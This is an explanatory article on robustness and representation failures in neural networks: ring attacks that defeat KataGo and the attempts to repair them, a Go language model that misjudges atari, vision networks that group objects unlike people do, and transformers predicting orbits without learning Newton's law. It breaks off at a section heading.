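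Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, and an expert player on their team analysed one of its wins. The adversary played poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. From move 20, the adversary built a small group that any player would normally consider dead. From move 74, it slowly surrounded the ring of stones that KataGo had placed around that group. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and the ring could no longer be saved.

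This program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which used 4,096 visits per move. For most of the game, KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The program beat KataGo despite being weak at Go. On a public server it ranked at about the level of a novice, and a novice on the research team beat it. People can also use the ring against KataGo. After studying the program's games, the team's expert won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

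Wang and colleagues had earlier found a different weakness in KataGo. Without search, it sometimes passed too early and lost under automatic scoring. Some people doubted that these failures were real, because human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would have won some of the games by that custom. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on, with its settings for human customs switched off. The dispute doesn't affect the ring games, because KataGo loses a huge group in them by ordinary capture.

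### What the ring changes inside the network

To test whether the ring causes the error, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical boards. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups were alive or dead, or which moves were best. But many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently. Since so little else changed, the ring is the likely cause.

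Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal values for the two boards. The network has about 40 layers of 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, a few channels differed strongly between the closed ring and the broken one, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. As a control, they made a similar small change to a board where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out.

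In the channel comparison, part of the network responds to whether a ring is closed, but the network still misjudges whether the ring is safe. This suggests a narrower failure than Tseng and colleagues' claim that strong Go programs fail to represent ring shapes. Wang and colleagues warn that the error may begin in an earlier layer, and suggest altering these channels as a next step.

### More search

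When the network misjudges the ring, even a deep search often fails to find the capture in time. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a million search visits per move, and it lost 82% of 50 games. It still lost 72% with ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The expert also picked ten positions from lost games, each at KataGo's last chance to win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. More search therefore helps, but the opposing program had learned to set longer traps against deeper searches. When KataGo used ten million visits, its last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when it searched much less. A longer trap is harder to detect because the number of possible continuations grows with every move. Wang and colleagues also ran KataGo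 with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

### Three attempted repairs

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. The table shows how often each network lost to an opponent that used a ring. The figures for the 2022 and May 2023 networks come from Wang and colleagues.

| Network | Visits per move | Games lost |
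|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | 4,096 | 59% |
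| Nine-round defender | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The networks faced different opponents, so the table can't be used to rank them or to show that KataGo became worse between December 2023 and May 2024.

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original opponent, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But opponents with further training found other rings that worked. One beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits by building a larger, oblong ring.

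KataGo still had trouble after training on many rings. It had learned to handle those without learning to handle rings in general. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger number of examples might be enough, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute.

They also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. An opponent won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits by inducing it to give away two stones for nothing. This attack worked less well against deeper searches.

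The added positions may have been too alike because a person chose them. Tseng and colleagues instead trained KataGo against the attacking program, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

With enough search, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers in the great majority of games. The last attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, with a ring around a very small inner group. People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but a defence learned on some of them did not carry over reliably to the next. So poorly chosen examples do not fully explain the failure.

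The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues separately trained another attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the nine-round defender was weaker than the original 2022 network, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines the values at a point with those at nearby points. Information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups.

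A method that uses only local information can work on a line and fail on a ring. Suppose people standing in a line want to count their umbrellas. Each person adds his own to the total he hears from his neighbour and passes on the new total, so the last person has the right answer. If they stand in a circle and nobody remembers where the count began, it goes round again and includes the same umbrellas twice. KataGo may overestimate a ring's safety in a similar way, but the experiments don't establish this.

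A transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go-playing transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits, and it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board. It also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to Wang and colleagues' original program, which was never trained against it.

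The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Wu's idea may still be partly right, because a transformer could learn a local method too. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or a different design would solve the problem. They mention ResTNet, a 2024 hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

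### Why self-play is the suspect

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. The networks they tested learned by self-play, and the same attack works against other strong Go programs trained similarly, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

In self-play, both sides misjudge the same positions. If KataGo treats a ring as safe when it owns one, it also treats an enemy ring as safe and has no reason to attack it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the estimate. Rings are rare in normal games, so the mistake loses few games.

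This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from ruling out convolution. Tseng and colleagues also say the fault might lie in deep learning more generally. None of the three repairs removed self-play; even the nine-round defender played 82% of its games against itself. A more direct test would be to train an equally strong network another way, such as against a varied population of opponents, and see whether it could handle rings.

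All of these results concern networks from May 2024 or earlier. They do not show how well newer versions of KataGo handle rings.

### A language model that miscounts liberties

Judging whether a ring will survive requires some looking ahead, but recognizing atari only requires counting a group's liberties and checking whether there is exactly one. Chen, Deng and Paullada reported in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (October 2026) that a language model trained for Go often gets this wrong.

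*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LoGos, a model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. Ma and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions and counted a move as correct if KataGo had listed it among up to ten candidates. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of LoGos scored 88.1%. A specialized network that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%, and one that imitates beginners scored 67.4%.

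Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level. Their test is lenient, since a move can be on KataGo's list without being the best, but they found that test scores closely matched the results of games between several models. Amateur players who reviewed a sample of LoGos's answers accepted 96.5% of the moves but only 55.6% of the explanations.

Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on 9,398 moves, each with a Go term, an estimated chance of winning and a human comment. About 18% of the terms were "atari". The model's playing strength after this training is uncertain because Chen and colleagues did not measure it.

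They then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone. In one position, a certain move puts an enemy group in atari. In the other, the group has an extra liberty, so the same move does not put it in atari. The model received the list of moves so far and a grid showing every stone, which was enough information to distinguish the two cases.

It gave the right pair of answers for only 14.6% of these moves. For 58.1% it answered "atari" both times, for 25.8% it answered "atari" neither time, and for 1.5% it got both positions wrong. The model's answers do track atari to some extent. They changed in the right direction about ten times as often as in the wrong one, and for a different move that was atari in neither position, the model was right both times in 91.8% of pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that it recognizes what a group with few liberties looks like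 but doesn't reliably determine whether exactly one is left.

The model did worse on larger groups. When a move put a single group in atari, the model recognized this 69.8% of the time for groups of two stones and 58.0% for groups of five or more. A person may also take longer to count the liberties of a larger group, but uses the same method whatever the group's size.

LoGos learned from positions in human games that KataGo had annotated, and then from rewards for choosing moves that KataGo rated highly, so self-play is unlikely to be the cause. Chen and colleagues point to research suggesting that transformers tend to learn functions whose output changes little when one part of the input changes. Whether a group is in atari often depends on a single stone, so this tendency could make atari hard to learn. But they tested only one model and did not compare different kinds of training.

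The mistakes may also affect which moves the model rates higher. In the positions where the move was no longer atari, it was usually a bad move. KataGo estimated its average chance of winning at 4.6%, compared with 48.6% for a good alternative. In only about 9% of these positions did the model rate one of the two moves above 50% and the other below. In that group, it rated the bad move higher 90.8% of the time when it had wrongly classified that move as atari, and 50% of the time when it had not. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the wrong classification caused the higher rating. Another error in how the model processed the position may have caused both.

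## Can a vision network name a thousand kinds of object and misplace animals?

No rule determines how similar a lizard is to a fern, unlike whether a group of Go stones is in atari. Researchers therefore study how a vision network groups objects by comparing its representations with people's similarity judgements. Networks that are very good at naming objects often match these judgements poorly, especially when the pictures come from broadly different categories.

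Many of the networks below learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, each labeled as one of 1,000 kinds of object, including many breeds of dog.

### The odd-one-out test

In this test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Her answer also shows which two she finds most alike. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give an easy example with a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where people and networks both pick the cake.

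Most vision networks cannot follow an instruction to pick a picture, so researchers work out the answer from the representations. Each image *i* has a list of numbers **x**ᵢ, and the similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists:

*S*ᵢⱼ = **x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ.

You calculate the similarity between two images by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. The two images with the highest similarity count as the closest pair, and the third is the odd one out.

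Suppose a network represents each picture with only two numbers. The first measures how green and mottled the picture is, and the second is 1 for an animal and 0 for anything else.

| Picture | Green and mottled | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 3 | 1 |
| Fern | 3 | 0 |
| Penguin | 0 | 1 |

The similarity of the lizard and the fern is 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9. For the lizard and the penguin it is 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and for the fern and the penguin it is 0. The network's odd one out is therefore the penguin, though most people would probably pick the fern.

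Multiplying the "animal" column by four gives the lizard and the penguin a similarity of 16. The lizard and the fern still have 9, so the fern becomes the odd one out. The first version of the network also distinguished animals from plants, but the distinction had too little weight to affect the answer. The same thing can happen in real representations, which have hundreds of numbers, few with such a clear meaning.

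### Broad, fine and boundary triplets

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this test to compare people and networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025). They collected odd-one-out judgements of ImageNet photographs from 473 people and called the dataset Levels because it contains three kinds of triplet. A broad triplet shows three different categories, a fine triplet shows three members of one category, and a class-boundary triplet shows two members of one category and one of another.

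Five people judged each triplet, and the majority answer became the standard for the networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the other four. On broad triplets people agreed only 61.92% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. They also took longer on broad triplets, with a median of 3.25 seconds compared with 2.04 seconds on class-boundary ones.

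The table shows how often some of the networks agreed with the majority, to the nearest whole per cent. All are transformers, and they differ mainly in what they learned from.

| Network | Learned from | Broad | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36 | 46 | 89 |
| ViT-L (larger) | ImageNet labels | 35 | 41 | 94 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43 | 49 | 70 |
| SigLIP | Matching images to text | 47 | 53 | 82 |
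| DINOv1 | Images alone | 52 | 63 | 90 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 57 | 58 | 90 |
| *Agreement between people* | | 62 | 66 | 89 |

In the main comparison, scores on broad triplets ranged from 36.09% for ViT-B to 57.38% for DINOv2. ViT-L, which appears in the supplement, scored only 35.45% on broad triplets but had the highest score of all on class boundaries, 93.67%. It could tell that two pictures showed the same kind of object and a third did not, but when all three kinds were different, its choices matched people's barely more often than guessing would. A larger network did not help, since the smallest of the three ImageNet classifiers did best on broad triplets, with 40.08%.

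Language reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the same triplets, with written instructions, to two of Google's language models that accept images. On broad triplets, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%. The second score is close to the agreement between people, so the problem is much milder in Gemini 2.5 Pro than in the ImageNet classifiers.

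Some disagreements between networks and people are harmless. Lampinen and Greff show a triplet of lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, on which people also disagree with each other. Only the gazelle is an animal, so no answer could show that a network had failed to group animals together. Their triplet of a fox, a starfish and a cat is more telling. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the networks' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

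### Why a lizard ends up near plants

In ViT-B, Muttenthaler and colleagues found lizards close to some plants and fruits, with which they share texture, colour or background. The way a standard classifier learns makes this unsurprising. For each photograph, the usual training measure is

loss = −log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose it gives a photograph of an iguana a 70% chance of being an iguana. The loss is the same whether the remaining 30% goes to another lizard or to broccoli.

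The training therefore rewards the network for distinguishing iguanas from the other 999 kinds of object, but not for putting them nearer to penguins than to broccoli. The labels don't indicate that iguanas and penguins are both animals. Visual resemblance can determine how near the network puts two kinds when the training doesn't.

ImageNet labels cannot be the whole explanation, because DINOv1, DINOv2 and CapPa did not learn from them and also fell short of people on broad triplets. But the ImageNet classifiers did worst, as we would expect if the labels were part of the problem.

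### Teaching networks from imitated judgements

The obvious fix is to train the networks on human judgements. The THINGS dataset contains about 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people, but they cover only 1,854 images, one for each kind of object. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two networks directly on these answers, the networks overfitted, and in almost all cases they became worse at learning new categories from a single example. So the researchers built a network that imitates people's answers and used it to judge many more images.

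They began with a large version of SigLIP, which became the teacher. They left its weights alone and learned a linear adjustment of its representations,

**x**′ = **Wx** + **b**,

where **W** is a table of weights and **b** a list of constants. In the lizard example, multiplying the animal column by four is an adjustment of this kind. A penalty kept **W** close to a plain rescaling so that the teacher would not lose the finer distinctions it already made. The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.70%, where the most that people's own consistency allows is about 66.67%.

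The teacher learned how divided people were likely to be, as well as which answer was most common. For this, its three similarities become probabilities. The probability that *i* and *j* are the closest pair is

*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*S*′ᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(*S*′) over the three pairs).

If the adjusted similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then ran the teacher on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sorted them into clusters with similar representations. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities. They named this collection of artificial judgements AligNet.

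Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, on AligNet. Fine-tuning means further training of a network that has already learned something. Each student turned its own similarities into probabilities *q*, and training reduced the gap between the two sets,

gap = Σ *p* · log(*p* / *q*),

which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A second penalty discouraged large changes to the student's original weights.

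After this, all the students in the main comparison scored between 65.70% and 68.56% on broad triplets, above the 61.92% agreement between people. The students did not become better judges than people, because the majority answer of five people is less erratic than one person's answer. A network that captures the general tendency can therefore match the majority more often than a single person does.

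The students' other results did not get worse. All scored above 93% on class boundaries, and their scores on fine triplets also rose, except DINOv1's, which stayed at 62.92%. ViT-B's representations of lizards moved away from the plants and towards other animals.

Part of the improvement came from copying SigLIP, even without the human judgements. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students on the same kind of triplets from a SigLIP teacher that had not been adjusted to match those judgements. ViT-B still improved from 36% to 56% on broad triplets, compared with 68% under the adjusted teacher. DINOv2 fell from 57% to 49% with the unadjusted teacher and rose to 69% with the adjusted one. The human judgements clearly mattered, but a poor classifier could also gain a lot from a better network trained without them.

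### Does a more human arrangement help with other tasks?

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on one-shot learning, in which a simple classifier gets a single labelled picture of each category and must sort new pictures. The students did better than the original networks in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.

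The arrangement could matter when a network has to learn a category from a single labelled image. In the two-number example, suppose the network sees one lizard labelled "animal" and has to find more animals. The fern is closest to the lizard in the original representation, but the penguin is closest after the adjustment. The control limits what we can conclude from this, because students of the unadjusted teacher gained most of the same one-shot accuracy. The human judgements added a small, fairly consistent improvement.

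The researchers also used BREEDS, a set of four tests in which a category has different members in training and testing. The training pictures for "dog" might show Dalmatians and schnauzers, and the test pictures poodles and German shepherds. Every student did better than its original network on all four tests.

Robustness also improved, though less evenly. All the main students improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. On blurred or noisy images, and on drawings and sculptures of objects, the average gain was under two points, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse.

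### Eight classes instead of a thousand

AligNet changes how already trained networks arrange objects. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) asked whether a network would arrange objects more the way people do if it learned broad classes from the start. They trained networks from scratch on the same ImageNet photographs and changed only the labels. Some networks learned the usual 1,000 kinds, and others learned between 2 and 64 broad classes.

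To make the broad classes, they took a pretrained network, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. They recorded its representation of every photograph and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the representations varied most. They split the photographs in half along the first direction, which gave two classes. Adding a split along the second direction gave four classes, and a third gave eight, so *n* splits give 2ⁿ classes.

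The classes were very mixed. With eight classes from CLIP, each contained between about 94,000 and 221,000 photographs. CLIP's first direction roughly separated natural objects from manufactured ones. The second separated big cats from fruit on branches at its extremes, which is not a distinction people ordinarily use to sort objects.

To compare the trained networks with people, Mehta and Bonner used an earlier analysis that had turned the THINGS judgements into a list of 66 numbers for each of the 1,854 objects. From these lists they calculated how dissimilar people find every pair of objects, and they did the same with each network's representations. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities, rather than a count of answers to triplets. It is high if the pairs that people find most alike are also the pairs that the network represents most alike.

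A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched human judgements more closely than the same design trained on 1,000 classes, and it was closer to people for 82% of the objects. The 1,000-class network had learned its own task well, naming 74% of unfamiliar photographs correctly. The eight-class network also scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including versions of CLIP and DINOv3. However, those networks differed in many other ways, and the comparison did not include the AligNet students, which had learned from human judgements indirectly.

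Three more modern designs also matched people better when trained on broad classes than when trained on 1,000 classes. Networks that learned broad classes from only 10,000 photographs matched people better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

Mehta and Bonner also tested whether broad training helps only by simplifying the representation. They took a network trained on 64 broad classes and one trained on 1,000 kinds, reduced each representation to its few most important directions, and compared both with people's judgements. If the 1,000-class network had the same broad arrangement beneath its finer detail, the reduction should have closed the gap between the two networks. But with three or more directions, the 64-class network still matched people better, so broad training had produced a different arrangement.

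### Where the broad classes come from

Training a network on only a few classes is not enough by itself to make it match brain activity well. As a control, Mehta and Bonner applied the same splitting procedure to the raw pixels of shrunken photographs. The resulting classes reflected low-level features such as brightness and contrast, so a white cat on snow might share a class with a white fridge but not with a black cat. A network can learn such classes without distinguishing cats from fridges. Networks trained on these classes matched recordings from higher visual areas in people and macaques less well than an untrained network did.

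The useful classes therefore depended partly on what CLIP, the network that supplied them, had already learned. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, but CLIP needed millions of captioned images to learn where to divide the classes. Another network can learn them quickly only because CLIP had already done so. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the small number of labels does not limit the knowledge that went into choosing them. This matters most for the result with 10,000 photographs, since CLIP had seen far more.

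The researchers therefore tried classes that did not come from a trained network's representations. First, they labelled each of the 1,000 kinds as natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, using a language model's suggestions, which they corrected. The resulting eight classes again produced a better match with people's judgements than the 1,000 kinds did, though not quite as good as the CLIP-derived classes. They also took classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific. With the WordNet classes, the advantage over the 1,000 kinds appeared only when there were ten or more classes.

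The result does not depend on CLIP, but both alternatives also rely on human knowledge of what the objects are. DINOv3, which learned without labels, is a better test of whether the classes could come from images alone. Its classes also worked, but networks trained on only two or four of them did not clearly beat the 1,000-class network. So broad labels can produce a human-like arrangement if something has already found good boundaries between the classes. The experiments don't show how a learner without that help would find them, and Mehta and Bonner leave open how a child's brain might do so.

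### What broad training costs

A network that can only choose among eight broad classes cannot name a Dalmatian, but it might still represent Dalmatians and poodles differently. If it does, a little further training would be enough for it to name them. Mehta and Bonner did not measure whether it does. They say that fine-grained recognition clearly needs more than a handful of broad classes, and suggest teaching the broad classes first and the details afterwards.

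Their comparison with people is also a weak test of fine distinctions. Most pairs among the 1,854 objects, such as a gorilla and an engine, belong to different broad groups. A network can therefore score well by keeping the groups apart, even if it arranges the members of each group poorly.

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network only on AligNet, with no earlier training on labels or text. It did as well as the fine-tuned networks on the BREEDS tests with the broadest categories. But in one-shot learning of the 1,000 ImageNet kinds, it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. SigLIP had also learned from many more images, so the type of training does not explain the whole difference.

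The fine-tuned students had no such trouble, and some became better at telling similar kinds apart. One network can evidently have both a broad arrangement and fine distinctions, and the trouble comes from leaving out the detailed training.

### Is the category missing?

A network that represents lizards as similar to ferns may still contain the information that lizards are animals. In the two-number example, a probe that reads only the second number identifies every animal correctly, even though the odd-one-out test gives the wrong answer. The test measures how much a distinction counts relative to everything else in the representation, not whether the distinction is present.

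Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the linear adjustment to each student's original representation without changing the network's weights. This is similar to a probe for "animal", which they did not report. If the adjustment alone improves the score, the network already contained the information in an easily readable form. The table shows the percentage agreement with people on broad triplets.

| Network | Original | Linear adjustment only | Fine-tuned on AligNet |
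|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36 | 41 | 68 |
| ViT-L | 35 | 42 | 69 |
| DINOv1 | 52 | 58 | 66 |
| DINOv2 | 57 | 66 | 69 |
| CapPa | 43 | 67 | 66 |
| SigLIP | 47 | 68 | 68 |

For SigLIP and CapPa, the adjustment did as much as fine-tuning the whole network. Both networks already had the broad distinctions but gave them little weight.

The adjustment, however, helped the ImageNet classifiers only a little. Their representations may lack some of the information or hold it in a more complicated form. The adjustment may also have been too weak to extract it, since it was learned from only 1,854 images, with a penalty for straying far from the original arrangement.

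Even a standard classifier can be made to detect animals crudely. Somebody can mark which of its 1,000 labels are animals and answer "animal" whenever the network gives one of them. This works for an iguana because "iguana" is on the list. It is less dependable for an animal that is not on the list, because the network may label it as something that only looks similar. A child who knows what an animal is can usually recognise one she has never seen before, but the list does not give the network that ability.

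BREEDS comes closer to testing this, because it measures whether a probe trained on some members of a category also works on others. The improvement after fine-tuning suggests that the original networks had the categories, but in a form that extended less well to new members.

The human standard has limits too. The instructions in the Levels experiment let people choose by meaning or by appearance, so they could acceptably group a lizard with a fern because both are green. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people's judgements depend on context and may differ between cultures, and that a technical system should not always copy them. The original arrangement might be more useful to a botanist searching for camouflaged lizards.

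Whether the classifier has failed also depends on what it is used for. Naming 1,000 kinds of object does not require the category "animal", so a network can do the task it was trained for without ever forming that category. The gap becomes a problem when someone uses the same representations for another purpose. For example, if a photo app finds pictures by similarity, a user who selects a lizard and asks for more animals may get ferns.

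## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the rules behind the data?

An image classifier can name a thousand kinds of object without the category "animal" because its labels don't require it. Even when a model must predict what happens next, which seems like a stricter test because the rules of a process determine the outcome, two quite different methods can make the same prediction. Astronomy has a famous example.

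### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, one of two points that help define the ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between the planet and the sun,

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

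Suppose a planet moves around its sun in a circle of radius 1, at a speed of 1, and an astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. The last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). A follower of Kepler fits a curve to all the recorded positions, finds the circle and moves 0.2 further along it, to (0.980, 0.199). A follower of Newton needs only the last two positions and the acceleration, which here is 1 towards the sun:

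next = 2 · current − previous + (time step)² · acceleration
= 2 · (1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) + 0.04 · (−1, 0) = (0.980, 0.199).

Nobody could tell from the answer which method produced it. But the two methods would give different answers if another star passed close by. The planet would leave its old ellipse, and Newton's law would still give its path once the second star's pull was added.

### A network that predicts planets

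Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a neural network resembles. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. The network predicted the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.

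They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the force at 1% of the recorded positions and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, though someone who knew Newton's law would need few examples to see that every force points at the sun and grows as the planet comes closer.

This was a fair test of what the network had learned, because the inputs contained the information it needed. The researchers had rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1. This removes the effect of the masses, so the rescaled forces depend only on where the planet is relative to the sun.

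In a second test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · *m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. For comparison, they ran the regression on predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

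The comparison somewhat favoured the simple method. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit leave the same record. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by revealing the force at two moments of every test orbit, after which only the distance varied. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so a strange one full of cosines shows that the predictions followed no simple law, but it doesn't show that the network was calculating cosines.

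Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on three language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and most of the predictions were again poor. But they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

### The inductive bias probe

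Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state, and a network might fail on it for an incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore built a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples fit both. For example, a postal worker who sorts new parcels by size rather than destination has a bias towards size.

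The test is easiest to follow in one of their simplest settings, a row of five places. An input *x* is a list of steps (left, right or stay) that starts at place 1, and its state φ(*x*) is the place where the list ends. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at place 2, so they have the same state. The test then goes as follows:

1. Give each state a random answer, 0 or 1. Place 2 might get 1 and place 3 might get 0.
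2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs with these answers.
3. Record the copy's answers to new inputs.
4. Start again with a fresh copy and new random answers, 100 times in all.

If the network thinks in places, so to speak, it should give the same answer to any two lists that end at the same place. Its answers for different places should vary independently from one round to the next. Two scores measure this:

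R-IB = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) )

Here *m*(*x*) is a fine-tuned copy's answer to *x*, and the probabilities are taken over all the rounds. R-IB measures how well the network respects states, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes them. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered 1 would respect every state but distinguish none. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative network.

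They tested five kinds of network on the row of places. All five had learned to predict the next step, and their top prediction was always legal. An LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting states and 0.92 for distinguishing them, but a transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. The transformer's top prediction never went past the end of the row, yet it often treated two lists of steps that ended at the same place as different.

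For the orbits, the random answers were numbers calculated from the planet's state, so the researchers measured how far apart two answers were:

closeness of *x* and *x*′ = −average of ( *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′) )².

They compared this with how close the pairs were for a method that used the true state. If the network generalised from the same state, pairs that were close for one would also be close for the other. But the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

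As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, the tester has to propose a world model before using the probe, so a low score shows only that the network does not generalise according to that model.

### What made the forces appear

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that the transformer had failed because of particular design choices, and they changed three of them.

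They started with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at the start of training. Neighbouring bins therefore began no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn which were close together, which it did badly. A linear probe of the published network could recover the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. With positions represented this poorly, anything that depends on distance is hard to calculate.

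Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so with this change small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

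The network still hadn't learned Newton's law. When its input included the past 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). The third change limited the input to the last two positions, and the probe then recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent forces. But it also supports Vafa and colleagues' view that accurate prediction is not evidence that a model has learned Newton's law. The networks that used more of the orbit's history made better predictions, but they did so by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did, so choosing a network by its accuracy would have meant choosing one of these.

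The third change also gives the network a strong hint. Two positions are enough to predict the next one only because of the form of Newton's equation and because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same pull. In the original data, the suns had between half and five times the mass of ours. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's location and speed, but working out how strongly its sun pulls takes at least a third position, so a network with a memory of two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

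Liu and colleagues used linear probes rather than repeating the original test, so it is still unknown whether their two-position network would learn forces from a few examples.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

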